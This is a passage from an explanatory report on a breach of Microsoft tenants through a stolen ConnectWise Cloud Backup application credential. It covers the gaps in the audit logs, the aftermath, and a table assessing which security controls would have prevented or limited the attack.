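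The logs could show that someone had obtained a token, and whether they had added a secret or changed a role, but were much weaker evidence of what the intruder had read. According to Huntress, reading the directory through Microsoft's programming interface leaves no audit entry. In the one audit log it had examined in detail by 16 October, Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened email or files, which is encouraging for that client but little evidence about the others. Dustin Bolander, who runs a contractor and a company that insures contractors, told Burke that nobody will ever know how many tenants the group breached.

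Under Microsoft's standard 180-day limit, audit records from 15 October will be deleted by mid-April 2027. A secret added that day could still work in 2028, so a contractor that looks after mid-April may find the secret but no record of who added it.

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no final count of victims and no public lawsuit over the attack. Seven weeks is a short time to prepare a lawsuit, especially for clients that can't tell what they lost. Regulators don't seem to have announced any action either, but contractors' incident reports to them are usually confidential. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) describes a separate attack that ConnectWise dealt with in November, in which criminals used an add-on to its ScreenConnect product to install malware on 288 computers.

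### Which controls would have worked

Many of the controls that Microsoft and others have introduced since 2020 apply to people who sign in or to agents that make mistakes, so they would have done little to stop an attacker who signed in as a trusted program.

| Control | Likely effect on the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second sign-in check for technicians | None | No technician signed in |
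| Granular roles with an end date (GDAP) | None | They don't cover application permissions |
| Removing unused applications | Would have prevented it at clients that no longer needed Cloud Backup | The sign-in needs a service principal in the tenant |
| Narrower permissions | Would have limited it | The intruders could still have read mail, but not made themselves administrators |
| Separate credential for each client | Would have limited it, unless the intruders got them all | One credential would have opened one tenant |
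| Identity the client controls | Would have limited it in the same way | The client could also have replaced the credential itself |
| Agent identity | Would have limited it slightly | Microsoft bars agent identities from the Global Administrator role |
| External identifier | None | An intruder acting as the supplier can send the right one |
| Limits on network addresses | Could have prevented the main wave | The requests came from an unfamiliar hosting company |
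| Short-lived tokens | Little | The intruders could request new ones |
| Access for one job | Would have limited it, if someone else opened and closed the access | Backups run often, so many tenants might still have been open |
| Attenuation and delegation records | None | The intruders started with everything the client had approved |
| Human approval | Would have limited it, for new secrets and administrator roles | Reading mail would still have needed no approval |
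| Separate backups and delayed deletion | None against theft | They can't take back copied data |
| Matching logs with a shared job number | Would have revealed it | The sign-ins would have matched no backup job |
| Duties to report incidents | Would have revealed it to more clients | Reports come after the break-in |

Removing unused applications is the easiest remedy, and Progressive Computing now reviews the applications in every tenant it manages. But a client that wanted backups had to keep Cloud Backup.

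Narrower permissions would also have helped those clients. A backup program has to read all of a client's mail to copy it, so a thief with its credential can always steal the mail. But it needs permission to write only when the client restores something, which is rare. ConnectWise could have made one application for copying and another for restoring, which clients would switch on only when they needed it. The copying application then could not have added secrets or changed roles. In a separate attack that Microsoft (2026) described in May, a group called Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to a service principal but failed because it lacked the permissions.

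The value of separate credentials is harder to judge. They would have limited the intruders to one client if the intruders copied a single key, but would have helped as little as Drift's separate tokens did if the intruders took over the signing system.

Restricting access by network address looks like the strongest control, since Okta used it to keep out the Drift thieves. But most clients probably couldn't have set such a limit for Cloud Backup, because Microsoft's address rules for programs have generally not covered applications that an outside firm shares across tenants. Microsoft or ConnectWise would have had to enforce the limit for everyone.

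Monitoring did work here. Huntress noticed the unfamiliar address and had a list of affected tenants by the next day. More careful thieves are harder to spot. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that criminals who misused trusted connections to Salesforce often looked just like the genuine programs and set off none of the usual sign-in alerts. A shared job number could expose such thieves even if they used a familiar address.

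But an intruder who needs only a few seconds per tenant will have moved on before a technician reads the alert. To limit the damage, software would have to disable the application automatically when a sign-in matches no job. If the software was wrong, clients would lose a night's backup, which for most of them is a smaller loss than their email.
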